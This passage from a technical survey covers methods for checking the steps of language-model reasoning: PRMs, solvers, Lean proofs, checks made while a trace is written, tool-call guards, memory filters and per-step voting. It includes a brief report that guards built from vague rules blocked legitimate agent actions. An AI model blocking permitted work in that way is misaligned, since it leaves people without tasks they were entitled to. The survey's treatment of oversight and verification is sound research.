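A PRM can also become less accurate when the reasoning model changes. PRM800K contains solutions written by a GPT-4 model, and Wang and colleagues found that a PRM trained on it was worse than theirs at judging solutions by open LLaMA models. They suspect that the difference in writing style and the smaller amount of data were responsible. Their own PRM had a similar problem after they used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model. When it picked among the improved model's solutions on MATH, its picks were right 41.1 percent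 of the time, slightly less than a majority vote (42.3 percent). A PRM may therefore need retraining whenever the model it checks improves, which is close to DeepSeek's complaint about the resources required.

There is less evidence on other subjects, but it is more encouraging. Lightman and colleagues tested their PRM on 234 questions from mathematics competitions and recent American school exams in physics, chemistry and calculus. It chose the right answer for 72.9 percent of them, against 63.8 percent for the ORM and 61.3 percent for majority voting. On chemistry alone, it beat majority voting by about 8 points. But the PRM was a version of GPT-4, and had presumably learned a good deal of chemistry before it was trained to score steps.

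Zhang and colleagues tested much smaller PRMs on tasks less like those they were trained on. Without any further training, they applied GPRM to failed runs by agents that shop online, carry out household tasks in a text simulation or answer research questions. The 14-billion-parameter version identified the earliest faulty step in 54 percent of the runs, compared with 45 percent for a debugging method built on GPT-4.1 and 28 percent for GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt.

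## Logic solvers and calculators that check each step: LogicTrack and VeryTrace

A PRM's score is a language model's estimate, and it can be wrong in the same ways as the reasoning it evaluates. A logic solver's proofs are exact, but it accepts only formal statements, so a system must first translate each step, usually with another language model.

### Entailment and solvers

Premises *entail* a conclusion if the conclusion is true in every situation where all the premises are true. "The school buys 4 boxes" and "each box holds 24 pens" together entail that the school buys 96 pens. They contradict the claim that it buys 84, and they neither entail nor contradict the claim that the pens are blue.

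A *solver* takes formal statements and searches for values that make all of them true. It reports that such values exist, that none can exist, or that it could not decide. To test entailment, a system gives the solver the premises together with the negation of the conclusion. If no values satisfy all of these statements, the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are, so the premises entail it.

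SMT-LIB is a common language for solvers. The first line of the faulty pens trace could look like this:

```
(declare-const boxes Int)
(declare-const per_box Int)
(declare-const bought Int)
(assert (= boxes 4))
(assert (= per_box 24))
(assert (= bought (* boxes per_box)))
(assert (not (= bought 84)))
(check-sat)
```

The solver returns "sat", for satisfiable, because setting `bought` to 96 makes every line true, so the 84 doesn't follow. If the last assertion contained 96 instead of 84, the solver would return "unsat" and the step would pass.

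### How LogicTrack uses the solver

*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) runs this test on each step before the reasoning model writes the next one. The model must write each step in three parts. The *context* lists the premises and earlier conclusions that the step uses, the *explanation* adds any background knowledge (such as "a father is a parent"), and the *conclusion* makes one new claim. In the pen example, the context is 4 boxes of 24 pens, the explanation is that the total equals boxes times pens per box, and the conclusion is 84 pens.

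GPT-4o-mini translates the step into SMT-LIB, trying again if the result is malformed, and the Z3 solver tests it. GPT-4o-mini also judges whether the context and explanation fit the question. The step's score combines the two:

score = λ × fidelity + (1 − λ) × verification.

Fidelity is 1 if the context comes from the given premises, the added common sense is acceptable and the statements don't contradict one another. Otherwise it is 0. Verification is 1 if the conclusion follows, and 0 if the solver refutes it or the translation stays malformed. If the solver can neither prove nor refute the conclusion, verification takes a fixed value between 0 and 1. A step passes if it scores at least 0.8 and the average over the trace stays at 0.5 or above.

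The solver refutes the 84, so LogicTrack deletes the line and asks the model for another, with a short note on what failed. Suppose the model now writes 96. The step passes, so LogicTrack adds "the school bought 96 pens" to the conclusions that later steps may use as context, and the model never writes the 21 or the 63.

This set can still contain unverified conclusions. If two retries fail, LogicTrack accepts the best-scoring candidate so that the model can continue. An undecided step may also pass, depending on the weights. Partial credit is meant for steps that are too hard for the solver, but these rules also seem to give it to plain non sequiturs, such as the claim that the pens are blue.

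### What LogicTrack changed

Hu and colleagues tested seven models on eight datasets, which include logic puzzles with invented words, science questions and tax law. The baseline used the same prompt without checking. The table shows averages over the eight datasets, in percent.

| Model | Correct answers, baseline | Correct answers, LogicTrack | Unverified steps, baseline | Unverified steps, LogicTrack |
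|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81.0 | 81.1 | 62.7 | 54.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.7 | 78.5 | 37.3 | 19.0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 68.5 | 70.4 | 38.3 | 25.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1 | 56.8 | 41.7 | 18.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.6 | 52.8 | 37.9 | 24.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.3 | 70.6 | 47.4 | 30.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.0 | 75.1 | 42.1 | 26.9 |

Averaged over the models, the share of unverified steps fell from 44 to 29 percent, but accuracy rose by only about 3 points. The drop in unverified steps is less impressive than it looks, because the same translator and solver choose the steps and then measure how many pass, so redrawing failed steps is bound to improve the measurement. The accuracy gain may also come partly from the extra attempts, which the baseline doesn't get.

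Accuracy and the share of verified steps do not always rise together. On LogiQA, a set of reading-comprehension questions, the share of GPT-4o-mini's steps that were unverified fell from 46 to 16 percent, but its accuracy also fell, from 62 to 55 percent. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 6,000 examples, many of which showed a rejected step followed by its correction. Without a solver, the trained model answered 68 percent of questions correctly, up from 55 percent before training, but 43 percent of its steps were unverified, about the same as before.

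An experiment on the tax-law questions tested the two parts of the score separately. For GPT-4o-mini, accuracy rose from 60 percent to 71 percent with the fidelity judgement alone and to 73 percent with the solver alone. For Llama 3.1 8B, the fidelity judgement alone did slightly better than the solver alone (64.0 against 62.5 percent). A model's opinion on whether a step fits the facts therefore helped final accuracy about as much as a proof did, although the solver raised the share of verified steps far more.

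### VeryTrace: execute the arithmetic, audit the rest

For 4 × 24, a calculator is enough. Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, translate a trace into a small programming language in which every step has a type. A *compute* step contains an expression and its claimed result. An *assume* step brings in a fact from the problem, and a *deduce* step draws a conclusion from earlier statements that it names. (A last type states the final answer.)

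An ordinary program executes the compute steps. In the faulty pens trace, it calculates 4 × 24 = 96 and reports that the step gives 84 instead. It also checks that each step cites only earlier statements, and tests any constraint the translator could write as an expression, such as a ban on a robot entering a certain square. A language model checks the other steps. For a deduction, it receives only the premises, the rule and the claim, and checks whether the claim follows by that rule.

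The reasoning model receives the error report and revises its trace, for up to five rounds. Unlike LogicTrack, VeryTrace checks only complete traces, so the model has already used the 84 in later steps by the time the program finds it. A later section describes programs that run similar checks while the model is still writing its trace.

Zhong and colleagues worried that a translator that sees the trace might adjust the facts to fit it. If the translator recorded 21 pens per box, the 84 would pass. They therefore have a model extract the facts from the question alone before the trace is translated. Compared with a single combined translation, this raised accuracy from 86.7 to 90.0 percent on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, a difference of one problem out of 30. It helped more on a robot-planning task (88.4 to 94.7) and slightly hurt on questions about family relationships (70.7 to 69.3).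 The separation is incomplete because, in the second stage, they instruct the translator to add any further assumptions it finds in the trace.

The main experiments compare VeryTrace with unchecked reasoning and with Chain-of-Verification, in which a model writes questions to check its own draft. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by two of the three models tested.

| Task | Model | Unchecked | Chain-of-Verification | VeryTrace |
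|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 3.3 | 3.3 | 26.7 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 83.3 | 86.7 | 90.0 |
| Robot planning | Llama 3.3 70B | 8.7 | 13.7 | 36.3 |
| Robot planning | Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 60.3 | 70.0 | 89.3 |
| Family relationships | Llama 3.3 70B | 36.7 | 44.0 | 61.7 |
| Family relationships | Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 36.0 | 70.3 | 70.0 |

The Qwen rows are the fairer test because Qwen3-Next Thinking translates and audits in every VeryTrace run, so Llama's gains partly reflect help from a much stronger model. When Qwen also does the original reasoning, VeryTrace's large gain over Chain-of-Verification is in planning. The two methods differ by one problem on AIME and tie on family relationships.

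The benefit is smallest on tasks where a program can execute the fewest steps. A program could check 81 percent of the compute steps on AIME and 62 to 71 percent in planning, but only 3 percent on family relationships. Even in planning, exact execution explains only a small part of the improvement. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the mechanical checks of constraints and computations with audits by a model, the average success rate over the three planning sizes was still about 87 percent, compared with 90 percent for the full system and 60 percent for unchecked reasoning. Most of the gain apparently comes from splitting the trace into explicit steps and returning specific feedback about errors.

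Used alone as a verifier on the school-mathematics part of ProcessBench, VeryTrace accepted 9.7 percent of what it should have rejected and rejected 11.4 percent of what it should have accepted. Steps in school arithmetic are among the easiest to execute, so these errors must come largely from the translation and the audits.

### SAFE: checking steps against documents

Many steps are claims about what a document states, which solvers and calculators cannot check. *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) addresses questions that require facts from several passages. Each step must state one fact as a *triple* of two things and the relation between them, such as (Lake Eden, is located in, Alberta). A verifier with 8 billion parameters compares the newest step with the passages and the earlier steps. If it finds an error, it returns the error type, a diagnosis and guidance for revising the step, and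 the reasoning model tries again before continuing.

One question asks whether Missisa Lake and Lake Eden are in the same country. The reasoning model placed Lake Eden in New York because one passage describes a community there called Eden. A model checking its own work accepted the step. The SAFE verifier rejected it and pointed to another passage that places the lake in Alberta.

Kwon and colleagues tested five models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on 3,000 questions from three datasets. Average accuracy was 76.7 percent without checking, 75.2 percent when the models checked their own steps, and 85.6 percent with SAFE. On MuSiQue, the hardest dataset, SAFE raised accuracy from 63.9 to 75.6 percent. Stronger models gained less in a test on 300 questions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite went from 85.0 to 88.0 percent and GPT-5.4 mini from 86.7 to 90.0 percent, a gain of about ten questions for each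 model.

These conditions suit SAFE. The researchers trained the verifier on training questions from the same three datasets and filtered out test questions whose answers their procedure could not trace to the passages. Besides diagnosing errors, the verifier gives guidance, often by naming the fact to look up next. With Gemma 3 12B, accuracy was 77.8 percent without verification, 81.9 percent with the diagnosis alone, and 86.2 percent with the diagnosis and guidance. About half of the total gain therefore comes from help with solving the problem. Some errors remain even when the feedback is correct, because the reasoning model does not always follow it.

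### How often the translation is wrong

A solver's proof applies only to the formal statements it receives. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) points out that a solver can be right about two different translations of the same problem, even if only one of them preserves the problem's meaning.

Translation fails in two ways, which *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) measures separately. Some translations don't run, which the system detects. Others run but mean the wrong thing, which can make the solver reject a correct step or prove an incorrect one. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) gives examples of these, such as a dropped "for all", an invented premise, or "like" and "likes" becoming two unrelated predicates.

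*Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) includes a count by hand. In that work, a model argues step by step that a short computer program is correct, and GPT-4.1 translates each step for Z3. The researchers inspected 108 translated steps and found 90 of them, or 83 percent, correct. Pure mathematics usually went well. Errors came from steps that divide a problem into cases, and from confusing an instruction to change a variable with a statement of equality. (As an instruction, x = x + 1 is ordinary. As an equation it is false for every number.)

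At 83 percent per step, and assuming independence, all four steps of the pens trace would be translated correctly only 48 percent of the time. That estimate is too pessimistic for simple arithmetic, and a faulty translation doesn't always change the verdict. The checks still helped in the original task, where GPT-4.1 used them to solve 445 of 460 programs in at least one of five runs, compared with 414 and 409 for two earlier methods. But in that task a separate program checks the finished result exactly, so a wrong verdict on a step wastes an attempt but can't let a wrong answer through. A system that relies on the step verdicts alone could accept a wrong answer.

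Newer models translate better. *Sage* (2026) translates mathematical problems and repairs the translations when it detects a fault. It reaches a fidelity of 85.7 percent with a recent 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. That model needed about 1.1 rounds on average, compared with 3.2 for an older one of similar size, but about one problem in seven still has a faulty translation. To address this, *Beyond Solver Verdicts* trains a language model to score how well a translation matches its source. This may well help, but the certainty of the whole check then depends on a learned score, as with a PRM.

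### Hidden assumptions

Even a perfect translation of an ordinary argument usually fails the solver's check, because people and models leave out premises that seem obvious. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Charlie, a boy born in 2005. The step "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023" doesn't follow without the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year.

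VeriCoT asks a language model to supply the premises a step is missing, either from the source text or from common sense, and then tests the step again. Feng and colleagues ran it on reasoning traces by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A trace passes only if every step passes.

| Dataset | Traces that pass without added premises | Traces that pass with added premises | Correct answers among passing traces | Correct answers among all traces |
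|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (logic puzzles) | 3.3% | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 2.9% | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| SARA (tax law) | 0.6% | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

The solver rejects nearly all traces without added premises. It still rejects most traces with them, mainly because VeriCoT could not find acceptable premises to support some step. Other traces fail because a step contradicts what came before or cannot be translated into the solver's language. Asking the model to revise its reasoning hardly reduced the translation failures.

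Passing the check is strong evidence of a right answer on the logic puzzles but not on the biomedical questions. Judging from the figures, BioASQ traces that failed were right about 80 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for those that passed. If a failed check ended the attempt on BioASQ, the system would discard three quarters of the traces for very little improvement in accuracy.

Adding premises can also let errors pass. The line 4 × 24 = 84 becomes valid if the explanation says that three pens in each box don't count. These systems again rely on a language model to judge whether such a premise is reasonable. VeriCoT's judge accepted 84 to 93 percent of the common-sense premises, depending on the dataset, and found 87 to 96 percent of the premises taken from source texts to be properly supported. LogicTrack's judge is told to be lenient and object only to direct conflicts, so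 it might accept the premise about the pens. But the solver requires the assumption to be stated, so a person who reads the list of premises would probably notice it.

### What proof assistants add

SMT solvers work well on arithmetic and simple logic, but much of mathematics needs induction, calculus or known theorems. A *proof assistant* such as Lean provides a language for stating and proving such results, and a large library of theorems that have already been proved. A person or a model has to find the proof, and Lean then checks every inference in it.

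Lean proofs consist of short commands called *tactics*. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) explains that a tactic that produces no error message is a sound step, even if later tactics fail or the proof remains unfinished. Lean therefore guarantees that the step is locally valid, but this guarantee covers only the formal proof.

*Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) reports poor results from having the reasoning model write Lean directly. On two sets of logic problems, the model's Lean output earned the reward for a verified proof only 13.8 and 4.4 percent of the time. The proofs that compiled often consisted of a single automatic command, which verifies the result without checking the reasoning in the model's written steps.

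*HERMES* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among several models. When the reasoning model reaches an important step, it pauses and calls a translator, which writes the claim as a Lean statement that must compile. A model then translates the statement back into English, and the reasoning model judges whether the result matches the original claim. If it does, an 8-billion-parameter prover tries to prove both the statement and its negation. For 4 × 24 = 84, the prover should quickly prove the negation, and the reasoning model would receive feedback that the equation is false. HERMES stores proved steps and gives the three most relevant ones to the translator as premises for later claims.

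Ospanov and colleagues report that HERMES improves average accuracy by 23 percent across four mathematics benchmarks. On AIME 2025, they report a 40 percent improvement with 80 percent less computation. HERMES uses less computation largely because it checks one trace as it develops instead of scoring many complete ones. The benchmarks are difficult, so the gains extend beyond school arithmetic.

Back-translation catches some translation errors, but the model that compares the two English versions may miss a small difference. Experts miss such differences too. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found formal statements in a standard benchmark that were easier than the original problems, because they omitted a condition, added a helpful assumption or covered only some of the numbers in question.

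Some steps also get no verdict. HERMES returns "verification failed" if the translator produces no acceptable statement or the prover can prove neither the claim nor its negation. The reasoning model may then proceed with caution, so an unverified step can enter the later reasoning. An earlier Lean-based checker, *Safe* (2025), which is unrelated to SAFE, lets a model skip the check for steps that it considers simple and is confident about. A model that is confident that 4 × 24 is 84 could well leave that error unchecked.

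*LeanPRM* (2026) uses the formal check in training instead of at inference. A model writes a proof in which every Lean step has a matching explanation in ordinary mathematical language. The results of Lean's checks, rather than rollouts, help to label the explanations. Failed attempts stay in the data as examples of errors if the mathematics was wrong. A PRM trained on these labels can score written steps without translating them into Lean.

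## Checking a trace while it is being written: interwhen

*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), a project led from Microsoft Research in India, checks a trace while the model is writing it, without requiring a fixed format. VeryTrace checks a trace only after the model has finished it, and LogicTrack makes the model write each step in a fixed form. Neither suits the long traces of reasoning models, where a result that later steps depend on may sit in the middle of a paragraph of guesses. Stopping to check every line would also slow the model down. An earlier *interwhen* abstract describes a first version that still asked the model to put its partial results into a custom format inside the trace. The later version gets these results from a copy of the trace.

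### Forking the trace

At regular intervals, the system *forks* the trace. It copies the text so far, adds a short prompt, and lets the same model continue the copy. In the pens problem, the prompt might be "The number of pens bought is", and the model would complete it with 84. A program then compares this with 4 × 24. Meanwhile, the model goes on writing the original trace. Because both versions start with the same text, the software can reuse the hidden states it has already computed, and most of the extra computation is for the few tokens added to the copy.

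The program tests *verifiable properties*, which are conditions on an intermediate result that it can evaluate as passed or failed. In one task, the model must answer a question about a maze drawn in text, such as how many right turns the path from the start to the exit takes. The copy must report where the start and exit are, then list every move so far with its coordinates, its direction, the kind of turn and a running count of turns. The properties are that the start and exit are in the right places, that each move leads to an open neighbouring cell, and that each turn has the right label. If the copy reports a move from (1, 2) down to (2, 2) and the maze has a wall at (2, 2), the second property fails.

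Three functions make up the method. For the maze, they look roughly like this:

```
extract(trace, k):
    copy = trace up to point k + "Let me list my moves so far:"
    return the moves the model writes in the copy

verify(moves, maze):
    if there is too little to judge:  return UNKNOWN
    for each move:
        if it hits a wall, skips a cell or mislabels a turn:
            return FAIL and a description of the error
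    return PASS

intervene(trace, k, description):     # only after FAIL
    delete everything in the trace after point k
    append "Wait, I made an error at step ..." + description
    let the model continue from there
```

In the experiments outside agent tasks, the system forks after every 40 paragraph breaks. It allows up to five corrections and then returns "No solution". Any answer it does return has passed the verifiers, unless the forked copy misreported the trace.

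### Correct traces and late detection

Checking doesn't change a correct trace, because the extra prompt and the reply to it exist only in the copy. Verification is also *asynchronous*, meaning that the model keeps writing without waiting for the verdict. Bhat and colleagues therefore expect no added delay on correct traces, although the copies use extra computation. They give no timings because their experiments ran on shared servers, where other jobs would have affected the results.

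The one exception is that a correct trace can end early. In Game of 24, the model has to combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. If the copy contains an expression that works, the system tells the model so and has it give its final answer. The maze task has a similar rule for a complete, correct path.

A wrong trace may continue for up to 40 paragraphs before the next fork, and longer while the verifier works. The rollback removes only the text after the fork. Suppose the model writes the 84, the 21 and the 63 before the fork, and the 7 while the verifier is checking. The system deletes the 7, but the other three numbers stay in the trace, followed by a message about the error.

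For mazes, interwhen inserts its feedback into the model's own reasoning. Adding feedback raised the probability of a correct answer by 32.6 percentage points on mazes and 7.9 on questions about maps. The approach still looks risky, because a wrong solution labelled as wrong influenced the next attempt in Cheng and colleagues' tests, and an instruction inserted into the model's own reasoning did almost nothing in Jeon and colleagues'. The feedback in interwhen may work better because it identifies a wrong move and gives the reason, instead of only asking the model to be concise.

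### When an interruption helps

A false alarm interrupts a model that was doing fine. Bhat and colleagues analyse the trade-off with a simple model in which a trace is either right or wrong at each check. Without a verifier, a right trace goes wrong with probability δ before the next check, and a wrong one recovers with probability γ. In the long run, the share of the time that it is right is

γ / (γ + δ).

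Now add a verifier that catches a share c of wrong states and raises a false alarm on a share f of right ones. Let r be the probability that feedback repairs a wrong trace, and s the probability that a right trace survives unnecessary feedback. The share becomes

b / (1 − a + b), with a = (1 − f)(1 − δ) + f·s and b = c·r + (1 − c)·γ.

Here a is the chance that a right trace stays right and b the chance that a wrong one recovers. Suppose a verifier has c = 0.8 and f = 0.05, with r = 0.5, s = 0.9 and δ = 0.02. If the model rarely recovers by itself (γ = 0.05), the verifier raises the share from 71 to 94 percent. If the model often recovers (γ = 0.4), the share is 95 percent with or without the verifier, and any more false alarms would make the verifier harmful. Von Recum and colleagues showed that frequent recovery is realistic for problems a reasoning model can already solve. If the verifier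 never raises false alarms, and its feedback repairs errors at least as often as the model does alone, checking cannot lower the share in this calculation.

### Results on puzzles, maps and code

Bhat and colleagues tested five kinds of problem. The maze and map questions come from a benchmark called SpatialEval.

| Task | What the copy reports | What the verifier checks |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | Moves and turns so far | Walls, coordinates and turn labels |
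| SpatialMap | Claims such as "the museum is north of the school" | Consistency with the relations in the question, using the Z3 solver |
| Game of 24 | The expression found so far | Each number used once, result equal to 24 |
| ZebraLogic (who lives in which house) | Houses filled in so far | Consistency with the clues, using Z3 |
| VERINA (programs and specifications in Lean) | A draft | Whether the draft compiles |

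The main model was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model. On SpatialMap, it answered 74.7 percent of questions correctly without checking and 84.7 percent with interwhen. Letting the model criticise its finished answer and try again reached 73.9 percent. On VERINA, interwhen beat this self-criticism method by up to 18 points while using slightly more tokens. On Game of 24, the gain was small (97.2 against 96.1 percent) because there was little room to improve, but interwhen used only 62 percent as many tokens as an unchecked trace, including those in the copies. Much of this reduction probably came from ending the trace at the first working expression.

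In an earlier version of the paper, Bhat and colleagues reported accuracy gains of up to 15 percentage points using at most 1.5 times the tokens. The gains were smallest on ZebraLogic and Maze with another model, QwQ-32B.

The methods that used more compute did no better. In best-of-4, the same Qwen3 model picked among its own traces. Tree of Thoughts is a beam search in which a model proposes each next step and rates the partial solutions from "sure" to "impossible". It used 7 to 18 times as many tokens as an unchecked trace and solved only 51.9 percent of the VERINA programming problems. On those problems, the model gave nearly every partial solution the same rating, so the search had almost no basis for choosing between them.

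These comparisons give interwhen an advantage, because it has an exact verifier and the other methods rely on a model's assessment. Bhat and colleagues therefore also gave the same verifiers to a method that checks only final answers, and allowed both methods up to four attempts. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Task | Final answers checked | Trace checked during writing |
|---|---|---|
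| Maze | 88.8 | 97.9 |
| SpatialMap | 74.8 | 85.3 |
| VERINA programs | 64.0 | 76.5 |

Checking only final answers gave about the same score on SpatialMap as no checking. Checking the trace as it is written still seems to have a 9-to-12-point advantage, though part of that may come from extra feedback, since a single interwhen attempt can include several corrections.

The method also works for a model that doesn't produce a long thinking trace. The instruction-following version of Qwen3-30B went from 69.8 to 90.6 percent on the largest ZebraLogic puzzles while using 3 percent more tokens.

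### Stopping early when there is no verifier

Many problems have no property that a program can test. For these, Bhat and colleagues use the same three functions to decide when to end the model's reasoning. The system extracts a candidate answer at intervals. If the last k candidates agree, it ends the reasoning and prompts the model for the final answer.

Bhat, Chanda and colleagues first reported that *interwhen* reduced token use by up to 30 percent. Their conference poster reports a reduction of up to 55 percent without loss of accuracy, and better results than two methods that stop when the model seems confident.

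Agreement shows that the model's answer has stopped changing, but that answer may be wrong. In the faulty pens trace, successive copies would agree on 7, and the system would stop before the model had any chance to go back and notice the 84. Early stopping saves the tokens that a model would generate after its answer stops changing, but it doesn't verify any step.

### Properties, correct answers and faithful copies

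For the puzzles, someone had to write the properties and a prompt that gets the copy to report the right information. In four of the five tasks, the verifier also comes close to solving the problem itself. Z3 can solve a ZebraLogic puzzle from the clues, and a short program can try every expression in Game of 24. These experiments are therefore good tests of whether feedback can steer a model, but solving such puzzles doesn't require a language model.

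VERINA is closer to real use, but a pass there means much less because a program can compile and still compute the wrong thing. Bhat and colleagues chose to check compilation because the model struggled more with Lean's syntax than with the logic of the problems. A draft that compiled in the copy still sometimes failed to compile when the model wrote it out as its final answer.

The copy may also report something that isn't in the trace. *Reasoning Theater* (2026), which cuts traces short and asks for an immediate answer, points out that a model answering this way can draw on its internal activations for all the earlier text and combine information as it answers. A copy of the faulty pens trace might therefore report 96, and the check would pass while the original trace continued from 84. The copy might also make a new mistake and cause a false alarm. The SpatialMap copy has about 800 tokens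 to write, which is plenty of room for new reasoning.

A related problem is that the copy may report a guess as a conclusion. A model solving a ZebraLogic puzzle may suppose that the Swede lives in the second house in order to show that this is impossible. The copy should leave this guess out, but its instructions are inconsistent. They tell it to include even tentative inferences, while the text that starts its reply limits it to the assignments it is sure of. Bhat and colleagues found extraction errors in only 0.04 percent of maze states, but a list of moves is unusually easy to report. The rate could well be higher for traces that contain many hypotheses.

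### Tool calls

An agent's later reasoning also depends on what it has done. A *tool call* is a request from the model to outside software, for example to look up an order or issue a refund. The result goes back into the model's input, and some calls change a database or send a message that can't be taken back. Tool calls are easier to check than reasoning because they have a fixed format. A program can read the name and arguments directly, and Bhat and colleagues found no extraction errors in 14,600 calls.

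Lara and Sharma, in *Introducing Interwhen*, give the example of an online shop whose policy requires refunds to go back to the original payment method. A verifier compares the refund account with the original one and, if they differ, tells the agent that the refund isn't allowed. The check runs in parallel, as before, for calls that the agent can reverse. A call that writes data has to wait for the verdict, because deleting the text afterwards wouldn't undo the call.

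For agents, a strong language model writes the verifiers from the policy document. This cost about $2 for the telecom part of τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents. A person compared all 20 telecom rules with their formal versions and found no mismatches. The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B when it receives all the customer's information at the start.

| Verifiers | Tasks completed | Tokens, relative to no verifiers |
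|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2% | 100% |
| From the written policy | 42.1% | 117% |
| Plus rules learned from failed runs | 71.1% | 97% |
| Plus a check that the agent has done everything the customer asked | 87.7% | 97% |

The written policy accounts for only 10 of the 55 points gained. Much of the rest comes from requirements that the policy left out or stated loosely. For instance, the policy allowed the agent to add at most 2 GB of data, while the test required exactly 2 GB. Bhat and colleagues found such rules in 10 training tasks separate from the test. The last row adds a small model that lists the necessary tool calls from the customer's request, which helps the agent do the task as much as it verifies the agent's work. GPT-5.4, a stronger model, gained less on a harder test of travel bookings, rising from 55.0 to 57.7 percent.

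Vague rules also cause problems. One safety benchmark has a rule against calling tools before obtaining the necessary information, and verifiers built from that rule blocked acceptable calls too. Agents became safer but completed fewer legitimate tasks.

Other work from 2026 also supports simple checks on tool calls. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), small agents without a guard made at least 33 calls that broke policy. With a guard they made none, and task success did not change significantly. Telling the agent which rule it had broken, instead of just refusing the call, raised recovered actions from 34 to 48. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that blocking a bad call can even raise task success, because the call would have corrupted a database beyond repair. *NOMOS* (2026) compared fixed rules with a language model that reviewed every call that would change data. Task success did not differ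 significantly, but the reviewer needed 347 model calls, while the rules needed none and took about 3 microseconds per decision.

### Stored notes

Agents that work for days or weeks can't keep everything in their input, so they save short notes and read them later. A wrong note can mislead the agent long after the conversation it came from has left the input.

*ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) checks each note before the agent saves it. A model rates how well the source supports the note five times, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the system saves the note if the average is at least 0.7. In the tests, half of the candidate notes had one wrong detail, such as Germany in place of Sweden. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of wrong notes among those saved fell from 50 to 34 percent on one set of real conversations and to 37 percent on another. On the first set, the gate also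 rejected 42 percent of the correct notes, often because the conversation only implied the fact or spread it over many turns. The sets contain only 50 and 41 pairs of notes.

Errors that arise naturally seem harder to catch. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, examined 391 model-written notes with no planted mistakes and found 78 that the history did not support. The typical fault is an unsupported link between true facts. For example, "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" needs evidence for the move, for the job, and for the claim that the job caused the move.

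Liu and Zhao's verifiers accepted 59 to 89 percent of the unsupported notes, depending on the model and the method. With Qwen3-30B and the most detailed method, the verifier accepted 91 percent of supported notes and 77 percent of unsupported ones. Filtering notes with this verifier would lower the share of unsupported notes in memory only from 20 to about 17 percent, and the agent would lose one supported note in eleven.

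## Voting on every step: a million-move puzzle without an error

Unlike the checks described so far, voting doesn't need a written rule, a formal translation or a model's judgement. The system asks a model for the same step several times and keeps the answer on which the replies agree. Most systems that use voting apply it to final answers, a method called *self-consistency*. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that votes on every step. MAKER solved a puzzle of 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

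The puzzle is Towers of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is just over a million for 20 disks. Reasoning models that write out the whole solution in one go usually succeed with up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves), but their success rate then falls to zero. Each move starts from the position the last one left, so one mistake ruins the whole solution. A model that gets 99.9 percent of moves right would make about a thousand mistakes in a million moves.

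### One move per call

MAKER, a project of Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, makes a fresh call to the model for every move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move, but no earlier history. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, and that position goes into the next prompt. Sinha and colleagues found that a history full of errors leads a model to make more of them. MAKER avoids this because an old error can affect only the position.

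For each move, MAKER samples replies until one answer leads every other by k votes. In the pens problem with k = 3, if the replies were 96, 84, 96, 96 and 96, the answer 96 would lead by 1, 0, 1, 2 and then 3 votes, which would end the vote. Only the winning answer goes into the next prompt, so the model never builds on the 84.

MAKER also discards any reply that is too long or breaks the required format, and samples another. Meyerson and colleagues call this *red-flagging*, and they expect such replies to be wrong more often than others. In one overlong reply, the model tried to move disk 2 out from under disk 1. It then counted three legal moves when the strategy should have left exactly one, and kept rechecking the position until it ran out of tokens.

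### The chance of a perfect run

Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise gives the same wrong answer every time. This is the worst case for a given p, since different wrong answers would split the votes against the right one. Suppose also that the votes are independent.

Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and every wrong vote for a right one. The swapped sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original contains exactly k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the swapped version. The same ratio holds for every such pair of sequences, so it is also the odds that the right answer wins. As a probability,

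P(right answer wins the step) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

A run of s steps is perfect only if the right answer wins every one of them:

P(perfect run) = [1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ.

With p = 0.999, the ratio (1 − p)/p is about 0.001. For k = 2, about one vote in a million is wrong, so the expected number of errors over 1,048,575 steps is 1.05, and the chance of having none is about 35 percent. For k = 3, about one vote in a billion is wrong, and the chance of an error-free run is 99.9 percent. The table gives the same calculation for less accurate models.

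| Lead required (k) | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 35% |
| 3 | 0% | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 0% | 98.9% | over 99.9% |
| 6 | 14% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 97.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

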